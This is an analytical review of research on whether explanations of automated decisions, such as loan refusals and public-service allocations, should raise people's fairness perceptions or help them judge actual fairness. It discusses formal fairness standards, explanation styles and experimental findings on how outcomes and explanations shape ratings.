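# Should explanations make decisions seem fairer? Positive versus calibrated fairness perceptions

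## Perceived fairness, fairness, and what explanations are for

Automated decision systems are software that makes or recommends decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a promotion. Many use statistical models that are hard to interpret, especially for the people affected by the decisions, and lawmakers have responded by requiring explanations. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, cite two such laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" behind certain automated decisions, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state their reasons when they turn an applicant down. Researchers who study these explanations often ask people how fair a decision seems after reading one. A higher rating often counts in the explanation's favour,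 though it is less obvious whether it should.

In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) constructed an example of a loan refusal from a public dataset of home-loan applications. A man applies online to a finance company for $71,000 over 480 months, for a property in an urban area. He earns $3,069 a month, has a good credit history, and has no co-applicant. The company's automated system rejects him. The company then sends him a list of the factors in the decision, ranked from credit history (most important) to gender (least). It also tells him that any one of three changes would have got him the loan: a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, a term of 408 months or less, or a property in a rural area. Suppose he reads all this and concludes the refusal was fair.

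We would want to know much more than he does before calling that a success. He has seen only his own file, so he cannot tell whether a woman with the same income would have got the loan. He has to take the company's account of its model on trust, and he doesn't know where the model came from. Schoeffer and colleagues trained it on part of a set of 480 past applications and estimated its accuracy at 80.1%, but "accuracy" means agreement with the lending decisions in the dataset. The records show who got a loan, not who repaid it, so a model that learned from biased decisions could score well by repeating them. We would also want to know whether he would have called the refusal fair if the system had been unfair. If so, his approval is no evidence that this refusal was fair.

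### Fairness by a stated standard

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision, procedure or system is. A fairness standard is a stated criterion for whether a system counts as fair, regardless of how people rate it. Two standards often come up in discussions of lending. Demographic parity holds when a system approves the same share of applicants in every group, such as women and men. Equality of opportunity holds when, among applicants who would repay, the system approves the same share in every group.

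Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equality of opportunity partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by picking qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the approval rates match. Equality of opportunity requires the lender to approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in each group. The two standards can conflict. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 60 in group B would repay. If a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people, equality of opportunity holds, but the approval rates are 80% and 60%, so demographic parity fails. If the lender instead approves 70 people in each group, including everyone in group B who would repay, demographic parity holds, but ten good applicants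 in group A lose their loans and equality of opportunity fails. The lender could meet both standards by approving 80 people in each group, including everyone who would repay, but 20 of the loans in group B would go bad.

Some conflicts cannot be resolved this way. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered systems that give each person a probability, and set three conditions. For loans, the first is that a score should match the repayment rate in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 70% repay. The second is that people who would repay should have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who would default should too. They proved that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate.

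This also happens in practice. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that American judges use to gauge the risk of reoffending, of bias against Black defendants. Schöffer (2023) recounts in *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* that they pointed to error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have received high risk scores. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. The two sides were applying different standards of fairness, and a tool can meet one without meeting the other.

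All the standards so far concern only who gets what. They don't cover how the system reached its decisions, which some people regard as a matter of fairness in its own right. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model can meet every standard criterion in its outputs and still be profoundly unfair in its reasoning. A claim that a system is fair is therefore incomplete unless it names the standard, and the applicant's letter would not establish whether the system is fair under any of those above.

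### The four dimensions of perceived fairness

Researchers on automated decisions borrowed their way of asking people about fairness from the study of organisations, where psychologists had spent decades asking employees about pay rises, appraisals and dismissals. Colquitt writes in *Organizational Justice* that people in these situations ask "Was that fair?" and not only "Was that good?" Perceived fairness is therefore separate, at least in principle, from outcome favourability, which is how good the decision is for the person judging it. The field now divides perceived fairness into four dimensions, which it added one at a time.

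Distributive fairness concerns the outcome. In an early theory from the 1960s, people compare the ratio of what they got out to what they put in with somebody else's ratio. The loan applicant might compare himself with a colleague who earns the same salary and got a mortgage. Binns and colleagues measure distributive fairness by asking people whether they agree that "The individual deserved this outcome given their circumstances or behaviour".

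Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. In the 1970s, research on courtrooms stressed the chance to present one's case, which an online loan form barely offers. Later theorists added consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information, a way to correct mistakes, conformity with ethical standards, and attention to the views of those affected. A typical item, from Schoeffer and colleagues, reads "Those procedures are free of bias."

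Interpersonal fairness is about politeness and respect. In *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021) suggest the question "Are the applicants treated with respect?" The concept is awkward to apply to software, and Binns and colleagues dropped questions about personal treatment after early testers struggled to interpret them.

Informational fairness concerns whether an explanation is honest, thorough and suited to the person receiving it. To measure it, Schoeffer and colleagues ask participants whether they agree with the statement "The automated decision system explains decision-making procedures thoroughly."

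Binns and colleagues set out a rationale for the legal right to an explanation that connects these dimensions. In theory, a good explanation (informational) lets people assess the process (procedural), and their view of the process then shapes their view of the result (distributive). But the items measure different things. An applicant who agrees that the company explained itself thoroughly has rated the letter, not the refusal, and a company could earn that rating just by improving the letter's writing. Whether the lender's procedures are "free of bias" doesn't depend on what the applicant believes, so an applicant who agrees that they are can be mistaken. A study that reports a rise in "perceived fairness" without naming the dimension leaves open which kind of judgement has changed.

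### Four styles of explanation

What the applicant can learn depends on the kind of explanation he gets. Binns and colleagues sorted technical proposals into four styles, keeping only those that work with any type of model and could plausibly satisfy European law. The sensitivity entry in the table below uses figures that Schoeffer and colleagues computed from their model; the other entries are illustrative.

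| Style | What it contains | Applied to the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Each input, with a measure of how far it counted for or against the applicant | Credit history: plus 6. Loan amount: minus 5. Income: minus 4. |
| Sensitivity | How much an input would have to differ to change the decision | With a term of 408 months or less, the company would have granted the loan. |
| Case-based | The most similar case in the data that trained the model | An earlier applicant earned $3,100 a month and wanted $70,000 over 480 months. The lender refused. |
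| Demographic | Statistics on outcomes for people in the same categories as the applicant | The company refuses 34% of unmarried applicants and 31% of applicants for urban property. |

The ranked list in the applicant's letter resembles input influence but leaves out the direction of each input's effect. Credit history comes first even though his is good, because the ranking describes the model's behaviour across applicants, not why his application failed. He may find it reassuring that gender comes last, but a model can pick up much the same information from a proxy feature, an input that stands in for a protected trait because the two are correlated.

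The sensitivity style is the most practical of the four because it gives him something to do next, though moving to the country is a lot to ask. He still learns nothing about how the lender treats other people. A case-based explanation includes only one other person, and a match with an earlier refusal offers little reassurance if that refusal was unjust. Demographic explanations come closest to providing the information he needs to assess demographic parity, but he would also need the figures for married and rural applicants. To assess equality of opportunity, he would need to know who would have repaid.

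### Decision subjects and decision-makers

The applicant is a decision subject, the person about whom a decision is made. In the example the system acts alone, but in many organisations it only makes a recommendation, which a decision-maker, such as a loan officer, uses to decide about someone else. Schoeffer and Kuehl stress how different these two roles are. A loan officer mainly wants to make good decisions by some measure, such as lending to people who will repay, and an explanation is useful to her if it helps her notice when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers can test this directly by checking whether her decisions improve.

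The applicant, who has no decision to improve, wants to know why the system turned him down and whether it is treating him fairly. He may also want grounds for a complaint or advice for his next application. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. It is not his job to audit the lender, and Schoeffer and Kuehl accept that others should do most of the vetting. But they argue that decision subjects still benefit from being able to judge a system's fairness when regulators or technical staff have checked it poorly or selectively.

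So there is an obvious yardstick for the loan officer but not for the applicant, which partly explains why researchers turned to ratings.

### How approval became a measure of success

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorts researchers' claims about how explanations benefit fairness into seven types. "Explainable AI" covers any method that makes the workings of an AI system easier to understand. The survey started from 1,003 records and ended with 175 articles, most of them found by database search and the rest by following citations. One type of claim is that explanations promote fairness in a general, unspecified sense. Three concern unfairness by a formal standard: that explanations help people detect it, trace its sources, or reduce it. The other three concern human judgement: that explanations inform people's judgements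 of fairness, improve their perceptions of fairness, and let them build their own ideas of fairness into a system.

Helping people judge whether a system is fair can conflict with making it seem fairer. Suppose the lender's model does mark women down, and an explanation makes this plain to a woman it has refused. Her rating of the system's fairness should then fall. If it does, the explanation has informed her judgement but failed to improve her perception.

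Improvement in perceived fairness nevertheless had several advantages as a measure. Deck and colleagues connect it with trust and acceptance, which organisations that deploy these systems want. They quote a 2018 paper by Ras and colleagues, which states that the aim of explaining individual decisions is to strengthen users' confidence that a system does not violate fairness. That aim does not include checking whether the system does violate fairness.

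The borrowed questionnaires also came with a way of thinking about fairness. In organisational research, according to Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, an act counts as just if most people perceive it to be so, and a strand of the field called "proactive" research focuses on creating perceptions of fairness. By that definition, a decision that seems fair to most people is fair, even if a few disagree. The definition seems less suited to a loan model, where the relevant facts are statistics that hardly any applicant will ever see.

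Schoeffer and Kuehl note that researchers also turned to people's perceptions to determine whether a system is fair because nobody could settle which formal criterion was right. Convenience probably played a part too, since a researcher can collect ratings of an invented loan refusal without having any system, let alone a fair and an unfair version to compare. Schoeffer and Kuehl found that most earlier studies of perceptions used systems that were hypothetical or that the researchers could not alter.

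None of this is an argument that higher fairness ratings are good in themselves, and Deck and colleagues complain that articles making that claim often give no argument for it. In 2018, Binns and colleagues had already worried about explanation styles that inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases. Schoeffer and Kuehl argue that anyone who aims for positive perceptions is tacitly assuming the system is fair, and they want perceptions to track actual fairness instead. Deck and colleagues endorse this alternative in their survey, but Schoeffer and Kuehl are two of its four authors, so the endorsement is not independent.

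## How much explanations raise perceived fairness

Psychologists were measuring how explanations affect perceived fairness long before anyone tried it with software. In these earlier studies, a person makes the decision, such as a manager who turns down a request and either gives a reason or doesn't.

### Explanations for human decisions

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled the results of 54 independent samples. They found that whether people got an explanation, and how adequate it was, strongly affected their judgements of fairness and how they responded, by cooperating, retaliating or withdrawing.

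They took their predictions from fairness theory, which the psychologists Folger and Cropanzano had developed a few years earlier. In this theory, people judge a bad event by imagining how it might have gone otherwise. They find it unfair if they would have been better off and the person responsible could and should have acted differently. Someone who makes an excuse denies that they could have acted differently, as when a bank manager refuses a loan because head office has frozen all lending. Someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but denies that they should have acted differently, as when the manager says that she could approve the loan but that it would be wrong to lend to someone who will struggle to repay.

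Shaw and colleagues found that excuses helped more than justifications. That is slightly awkward for anyone who hopes that explanations help people judge decisions on their merits, because an excuse doesn't defend the decision at all. It only moves the responsibility elsewhere. (A bank employee who blames the computer is making one too.)

Explanations also helped more after unfavourable outcomes. This fits the theory, since people who get what they want have little reason to imagine alternatives.

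Explanations also make hiring seem fairer, according to a meta-analysis of 26 samples with 3,481 people, drawn from both real hiring and laboratory simulations. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) found that explanations also improved people's opinion of the employer, their motivation to do well on tests and their scores on cognitive ability tests. The effect on perceived fairness was larger for personality tests than for cognitive ones, perhaps because a personality test's relevance to the job is less obvious. If explanations changed test scores, applicants must have received at least some of them before taking the test, unlike the loan applicant, whose letter comes after the rejection.

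Truxillo and colleagues also found larger effects on fairness in the field than in the laboratory. In most experiments on automated decisions, people read about an invented case. If the same is true of these experiments, they understate how much explanations affect people with something at stake. But most of them use refusals, where Shaw and colleagues found that explanations help most, so they probably overstate the average effect across all decisions, good and bad. It's hard to say which bias is larger.

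### Reasons for public decisions

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an online experiment with 4,250 people, recruited to match the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each participant read three cases. In one, an asylum seeker from Afghanistan asks to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, to be closer to his sister. In another, a mother wants a place for her three-year-old at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance. In the third, a business psychology graduate applies for a master's programme in psychology.

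Some participants read letters with an official's signature, and others read letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also varied in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, all five versions refused the mother a place. The first gave no reason. The second said only that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations". The third gave the general rule that allocation depends on the capacity of the centres a parent has selected. The fourth gave this rule and added that the centres she had chosen had no free places. The fifth gave the rule and added that she might have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. This is an explanation in the sensitivity style, often called "counterfactual".

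Participants rated the fairness of the decision and the treatment of the applicant on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
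| Rule, and what would have changed the outcome | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule, and the cause of this outcome | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The largest gain, 1.22 points, is about a fifth of the scale's range, a substantial change for a sentence or two of text. But within each case, the kind of reason, the kind of decision-maker and personal characteristics such as age and experience together accounted for only 7% to 12% of the variation in participants' ratings.

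Reasons specific to the applicant's case raised perceived fairness more for automated decisions than for human ones. When given no reason, participants rated automated decisions roughly half a point below human ones. With a case-specific reason, the difference shrank to about 0.2. Henning and Langenbach present such reasons as a way to make automated systems more acceptable to the public.

The size of the effect also depended on the case. Telling the mother that the centres were full added 1.46 points, while the equivalent reason added only 0.63 for the asylum seeker. The larger effect for the mother seems reasonable, since a lack of places is about as complete an answer as an authority can give. The university case is harder to explain. When a human had made the decision, participants rated the bare reference to regulations about as highly as a reason specific to the student. They also rated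 it more highly than the general rule, which contained more information.

### Rejection by an AI recruiter

Explanations had a smaller effect in *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), an experiment with 921 working-age Austrians. Participants imagined applying to be a senior marketing manager and sitting through an unpleasant interview with questions that felt too personal. Either a human recruiter or an AI chatbot conducted the interview and picked the candidates for the next round. Participants then received a rejection email. For half of them, it explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field, along with experience in senior management and in the industry.

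On five-point scales, the explanation raised the average rating of the AI's decision from 1.86 to 2.18 and ratings of its selection process by about 0.4 points. These gains are 8% and 10% of the scale, around half of what the best reasons achieved for automated decisions in the German experiment. When a human recruiter made the decision, the explanation raised ratings of the process by about 0.2 points but made almost no difference to ratings of the decision (0.05 points, well within chance). The abstract states that explanations improved all the ratings "irrespective of the decision being made by an AI or human", but the ratings of the human recruiter's decision don't support this.

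Every average in the experiment was below the midpoint of the scale, with or without an explanation, so the explanation only made the rejection seem less unfair.

Oddly, the email raised ratings of the process without giving any information about it. The email described the successful candidates' qualifications, but not how the company ran its interviews or why the questions were so personal. The scenarios came from a 2001 study of human recruiters by Gilliland and colleagues, who also wrongly predicted that this sort of explanation would leave ratings of the process unchanged. Perhaps people take a company's openness about one thing as a sign that it behaves decently in general, or perhaps a slightly better mood carries over from one question to the next.

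### More information and the right to appeal

The studies so far mostly compare an explanation with none. *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) varied how much information people got, using the same lending data as the loan refusal described earlier. Its 397 usable responses came from an online sample that was young and nearly half students. Everyone read about applicants whom the company had refused. One group learned nothing more, and another also saw the factors the system had considered, with the applicant's details. A third group got the factors and a ranking of their importance. The last group got essentially the explanation given to the man who wanted $71,000, with all of this information plus three changes, any one of which would have secured the loan.

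Participants rated informational fairness and the trustworthiness of the system on five-point scales. They also had the chance to say what information was missing.

| Information about the refusal | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Factors and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Factors, ranking and changes | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

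The rise in informational fairness from 2.71 to 3.68 is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. But people were rating the explanation, not the refusal, and people who receive more information are more likely to agree that they received enough.

Trustworthiness, which is closer to a judgment of the system, rose only about half as much. No single addition had a statistically significant effect on it, though larger combinations did. The comparison with the first group is also flawed, because only the other three groups learned that the decision was automated.

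In a statistical model of the answers, more information went with more trust overall, but only because it went with higher informational fairness. Among people equally satisfied with the information, those who had received more of it trusted the system slightly less. The written comments suggest why. Many participants objected to seeing gender, education or marital status on the list of factors. Some assumed that the company was using gender to discriminate, and many felt better when the ranking put gender last. So a thorough explanation could reassure people even though some of the factors it listed worried them, and in this experiment the reassurance was stronger.

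Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured informational and procedural fairness separately. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Participants always saw which details the bank had asked for. Yurrita and colleagues then varied four things independently:

- whether Kim received an explanation, with the weight of each input and the changes that would have led to approval
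- whether a bank employee checked decisions about which the system was less confident
- whether Kim could appeal, either by sending further information or by asking a different person to decide
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

Explanations had a large effect on ratings of informational fairness, accounting for 22% of the variation after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. The right to appeal had a smaller effect on procedural fairness, at 14%, and the kind of appeal the bank offered made little difference. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. The purpose of the loan didn't change any of these results.

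Explanations had little effect on perceived procedural fairness. In an exploratory analysis, they raised agreement that the process was consistent, one of the seven items in the procedural measure. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people who see the weight of each factor may conclude that the bank applies the same criteria to everyone. An explanation of Kim's case alone doesn't establish this, although it is a natural inference.

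This matters because procedural fairness was much more closely connected to people's overall verdict. A one-point difference in procedural fairness was associated with a 0.87-point difference in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. These are correlations, and people's overall verdict may have influenced their answers to the narrower questions. Still, they suggest that a bank wanting its refusals to seem fairer might do more by adding an appeals procedure than by improving its letters. But even participants who read that Kim could appeal mostly disagreed that Kim had a voice in the process.

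### Null and mixed results

The results look weaker in some earlier work. Binns and colleagues gave 325 people a series of 12 cases about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, all of which ended badly for the person concerned. Each participant saw only one of the four styles of explanation, or none. The style mostly made no significant difference to ratings, but it did affect whether people thought the factors were appropriate and, for loans only, whether they thought the process was fair.

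In a second experiment, 65 people saw the same applicant turned away by four different lenders or insurers, each using a different style of explanation. This time, style affected ratings of the process and of the factors, and for loans it also affected whether people thought the outcome was deserved. Case-based explanations were rated worst, especially compared with the sensitivity style. In one case-based explanation, an insurer denies a driver, Sarah, its cheapest rate because Claire, a customer with a similar record, later had an accident. In earlier interviews, several people had objected to this kind of reasoning because what happened to someone else might have had its own causes.

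Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and attend to the details of the case instead. Differences between styles stand out when people see the styles side by side. Showing people four explanations of one refusal may also prompt them to rank the explanations. A loan applicant normally gets one letter, so the first experiment is the better guide to most refusals, though someone who applies to several lenders could compare styles as the second group did.

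For the first experiment, Binns and colleagues report tests that compare the four explanation styles with each other, not with the group that got no explanation, so the results aren't evidence that explanations don't affect perceived fairness. In the German experiment, Henning and Langenbach similarly found no significant difference, averaged over the three cases, between telling applicants the cause of a decision and telling them what would have changed it. Both made decisions seem much fairer than giving no explanation did. The two experiments are compatible if giving people specific information matters more than the form it takes.

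Other early results are harder to reconcile. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies found by March 2021, most of them from the United States. One study found that explanations raised the perceived fairness of a news recommender. One experiment found that transparency more generally raised perceived fairness, while another found that the degree of transparency made no difference. The studies also measured perceived fairness in different ways. Some asked a single question about how fair a decision was, while others adapted questionnaires from research on human decisions. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for perceived fairness in automated decisions.

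The most telling result in the review comes from a 2019 study by Lee, Jain and colleagues of an algorithm that divides things between people. Explanations raised perceived fairness when they helped people see that the division was equal, and lowered it when they helped people see that it was uneven. So whether explanations raise fairness ratings can depend on what they reveal.

The later experiments described above strengthen the case that explanations can raise ratings after a refusal. All four found an increase in at least one measure, and the largest had over 400 people in each of its ten groups. They also help explain the mixed results up to 2021. Whether a study finds an effect seems to depend a good deal on which dimension of fairness it measures. It also depends on how specific the explanation is and whether a person or a machine made the decision. Ratings of informational fairness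 seem to rise more readily than ratings of the outcome's fairness. However, four experiments cover only part of the field, and none of them followed real applicants who had been refused.

### Ratings without a fair and an unfair system

None of the four experiments compared a fair system with an unfair one. Henning and Langenbach treated fairness as a subjective assessment, so their cases don't specify whether the authority acted fairly. Schoeffer and colleagues informally checked their lending model for obvious problems, but saw no need to measure how fair it was because they weren't asking participants to judge that.

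This makes it impossible to tell whether the higher ratings were deserved. Suppose the daycare authority really did allocate places by its rule, and the centres filled up before the mother's turn came. Then the letter gives her a good reason to think better of the refusal. Now suppose an official gave the last place to a friend's child. The centres are still full, so the authority can send her the same letter, every word of it true, and she would presumably give it the same rating. (Whether she would rate it the same way if she had got the place is a separate question, since people tend to think better of decisions that go in their favour.)

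Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem at the end of their paper. They propose building a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one and comparing how people react to each, as a few other researchers have done. Ideally, they say, explaining more about the untrustworthy system would raise informational fairness and lower trust. If trust rose regardless of how the system behaved, they write, it would point to serious over-reliance.

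## How favourable outcomes and credible sources shape fairness judgments

All five letters in the German daycare case refused the mother a place, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would have rated the same authority if it had offered her one. The experiment also didn't vary how much people trusted the authority. Both the outcome and trust probably affect fairness judgments. A sceptic might even argue that explanations raise perceived fairness largely through these two factors, and that people call a decision fair because it went their way or because they trust whoever explained it, with the reasons themselves having little effect.

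This could mean several things. For the man whose loan application failed, it could mean that:

- outcomes and sources outweigh explanations, so that getting the loan, or respecting the lender, would change his rating more than anything in the letter
- outcomes and sources change how well explanations work, so that the same letter does more for him after a refusal than after an approval, or more if he trusts the lender
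- outcomes and sources are the route by which explanations work, so that the letter raises his rating by making the refusal seem less bad or the lender more honest

*Trust in Organizational Settings* (Dirks and Ferrin, 2001) similarly distinguishes trust that has good effects directly from trust that creates the conditions for other factors to have them.

To show that outcomes affect perceived fairness more than explanations do, a researcher has to vary both and compare the sizes of their effects. To show that outcomes change how much an explanation improves perceived fairness, the researcher has to compare the explanation's effects after favourable and unfavourable decisions. To show that an explanation improves perceived fairness by making the lender more credible, the researcher also has to measure credibility, and find that the explanation raises it and that greater credibility leads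 to higher fairness ratings.

### Favourable outcomes and fair outcomes

A fair outcome is one that a person deserves by some standard, which may not be the outcome that favours them. A borrower who lies about his income and gets a loan has a favourable outcome but not a fair one. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) cites Skitka and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 studies, which found that the two can also be distinguished in people's answers.

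Favourable outcomes and fair outcomes are still closely related. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) used one term for both in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, a review of 45 samples. They cite laboratory studies in which giving people a better outcome made them think it fairer. They also note that people tend to overestimate their own contributions, so a good outcome easily looks deserved. This is compatible with Skitka and colleagues' result, since two things can be distinct and still affect each other. But it can mislead researchers who measure the "outcome" by asking people how fair it was, because the answers will almost inevitably correlate with ratings of fairness in general.

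The difference is easiest to see when people judge decisions about somebody else. In *Who Made That Decision and Why?*, Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2024) showed 3,068 American online workers a recommendation about a job candidate who was above or below average. A human expert or an AI system recommended hiring the candidate, not hiring them, or neither. Participants gave high ratings when the recommendation suited the candidate, including when a weak candidate was turned away, and low ratings when it didn't. They had nothing to gain from the result and seem to have considered whether the candidate deserved it.

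### Personal results and evidence of bias

People behave differently when they have something to gain. Wang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. Participants read about how the organisation had built the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates. In one version, the rates were between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. In the other, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and 6.7% for Native Americans.

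Participants then submitted their worker ID and were told whether they had passed. The result was random, which they found out only at the end. The table shows how various differences affected the seven-point fairness ratings of the 579 people in the analysis.

| Difference between participants | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Failed instead of passing | −1.03 |
| Saw unequal instead of equal error rates | −0.40 |
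| Had expected to pass instead of fail | +0.66 |
| Read that the organisation publishes details of the algorithm | −0.15 (within chance) |

A person's own result affected their fairness ratings more than two and a half times as much as evidence of bias did. The result accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 2% for the error rates.

Suppose two lenders use equally biased systems, but one approves 80% of applicants and the other 50%. If applicants react as these workers did, the first lender's average fairness rating will be about 0.3 points higher, although its system is no fairer. A lender could offset the entire drop in ratings caused by bias by raising its approval rate by 38 percentage points. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who uses user feedback to check whether an algorithm is fair has to account for this effect.

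Self-interest may not be the only reason people rate an algorithm as less fair when it gives them a fail. A worker who knows her work is good then has evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes, and she might reasonably rate it lower. But participants who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed than when they passed, even though a fail should have suggested to them that the algorithm worked. (Some may have expected to fail because they thought the algorithm was biased. One woman over 54 wrote that it put her at a double disadvantage.) Participants with more than a bachelor's degree gave nearly the same ratings whether they passed or failed, though there were only 70 of them.

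The experiment supports the claim that outcomes outweigh other information, even information that bears directly on fairness. It is a weaker test of explanations, because the "transparent" version only mentioned that the organisation publishes details such as the features it uses, and nobody was told the reason for their own result. Wang and colleagues also suspect that some participants didn't believe the descriptions.

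Transparency did widen the gap in perceived fairness between the biased and unbiased algorithms by 0.49 points. It made the biased algorithm seem less fair and barely changed ratings of the unbiased one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of an organisation that is open about its accuracy. If the effect is real, openness could help expose unfair systems. But the plausible range runs from 0.05 to 0.93, and this was one of ten such combinations in the analysis, so the result may well be due to chance.

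### Telling students that a process is fair

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran a field experiment with real but modest stakes. The participants were 329 students on 39 courses at a German university who were about to receive topics for presentations or projects. Students entered their preferences online, and the same matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course. Some lecturers said they had assigned the topics themselves, while others said an AI system had. In 20 of the courses, the lecturer also told students twice that the process was fair, and the survey included a reminder of this.

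The message had no effect. Average fairness ratings were about 3.8 out of 5 with it and 3.7 without. Esch and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.19, meaning that the data were about five times more likely if the message made no difference than if it made one. The message also didn't help students with disappointing topics in particular.

By contrast, fairness ratings followed students' satisfaction with their own topics very closely, with a Bayes factor above 10^42. Students who thought their allocation more favourable also gave higher ratings for how well the lecturer or system had communicated and how respectfully they had been treated, although a good topic is not evidence of either. This is a problem for studies of informational fairness, because ratings can depend on the outcome even when the questions are about the explanation.

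However, Esch and colleagues measured favourability by asking students after the allocation how favourable it was for them. Students who liked the process may have rated their topic more favourably as a result, and a good mood could have raised both their fairness and favourability ratings. Wang and colleagues could rule out both possibilities because participants passed or failed at random. In the German courses, the rank a student had given the topic beforehand would have been a more reliable measure.

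The message also asserted that the process was fair without giving any reason to think so, so it was not an explanation. The experiment is good evidence that a bare assurance affects fairness judgments much less than the outcome does, but a lecturer who had explained the matching rule might have had more influence.

### Comparing outcomes with real explanations

Favourable outcomes don't clearly raise fairness ratings more than explanations do. In Shulner-Tal and colleagues' experiment, participants saw a hiring recommendation with either no explanation or one of five kinds. When the recommendation came from an AI system, explaining what would have changed it raised fairness ratings by 0.46, and reporting an audit of the system raised them by 0.45. A recommendation to hire, compared with one to reject, raised them by 0.37. (These are units in a statistical model, not points on the rating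 scale.) When the recommendation came from a human expert, its direction mattered about as much, but none of the explanations made a detectable difference.

These participants were judging a decision about a stranger, which probably made the outcome matter less. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) asked people to imagine being the person affected. In one experiment, 177 students at an Asian university imagined a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and a job offer. In another, 421 Americans imagined a dispute with a co-worker over a bonus. When a human manager settled the dispute, people who lost rated the manager lower than people who won did, by 1.84 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 2.35 in the second. When an AI system settled it, the differences were about 0.9 and 1.5 points.

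The German experiment on public decisions also used a seven-point scale, but its scenarios and questions were so different that its results can be compared with these figures only roughly. In that experiment, the best reasons added 0.82 points for human decisions and 1.22 for automated ones. The comparison suggests that outcomes matter much more than explanations when a human decides, but that the two matter about equally when a machine does. If so, the claim that outcomes outweigh explanations is too sweeping for automated decisions.

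### Explanations after bad news

The best-supported claim about outcomes is that they change how well explanations work. Brockner and Wiesenfeld looked at how outcomes and procedures combine, whereas earlier researchers had tended to study their effects separately. The most common pattern in their samples was that the fairness of a procedure matters more to people when the outcome is bad, and the outcome matters more when the procedure is unfair. People react worst when both are bad. In one experiment, students did clerical work and had the chance to steal money. They took the most when the experimenter had underpaid them and either treated them insensitively or given a poor basis for the payment.

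Brockner and Wiesenfeld count explanations as part of the procedure, and several of the studies they reviewed examine them directly. In a survey of 106 researchers who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, the quality of the journal's explanation was more closely tied to how fair they found the outcome when the journal had rejected their article than when it had invited a revision. At a financial company that banned smoking at work, thorough information about the ban made more difference to acceptance among heavier smokers. At a factory with a year-long pay freeze, communication about how and why the freeze had come about mattered most to the employees in the greatest hardship.

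*To justify or excuse?* found that explanations help more after unfavourable outcomes, which fits the same pattern. An obvious reason is that people look for explanations when something unexpected or unpleasant happens, so someone who gets a loan may not even read the letter explaining the decision.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld didn't calculate an average effect, because the studies measured too many different things, such as commitment to an employer and theft. They also list several studies that found no such pattern or found the reverse. Many of the results concern how people reacted to a decision, which is related to, but not the same as, how fair they thought it was.

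It is also unclear how far the pattern extends to automated decisions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reading that the organisation was transparent helped no more after a fail than after a pass. Shulner-Tal and colleagues report the opposite pattern in their own 2022 experiment, where explanations affected fairness ratings after good outcomes but hardly did after bad ones. The result for bad outcomes can't hold in general, given how much explanations improved ratings of refusals in the German experiment. But that experiment compared explanations mostly within refusals, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped more or less after favourable decisions.

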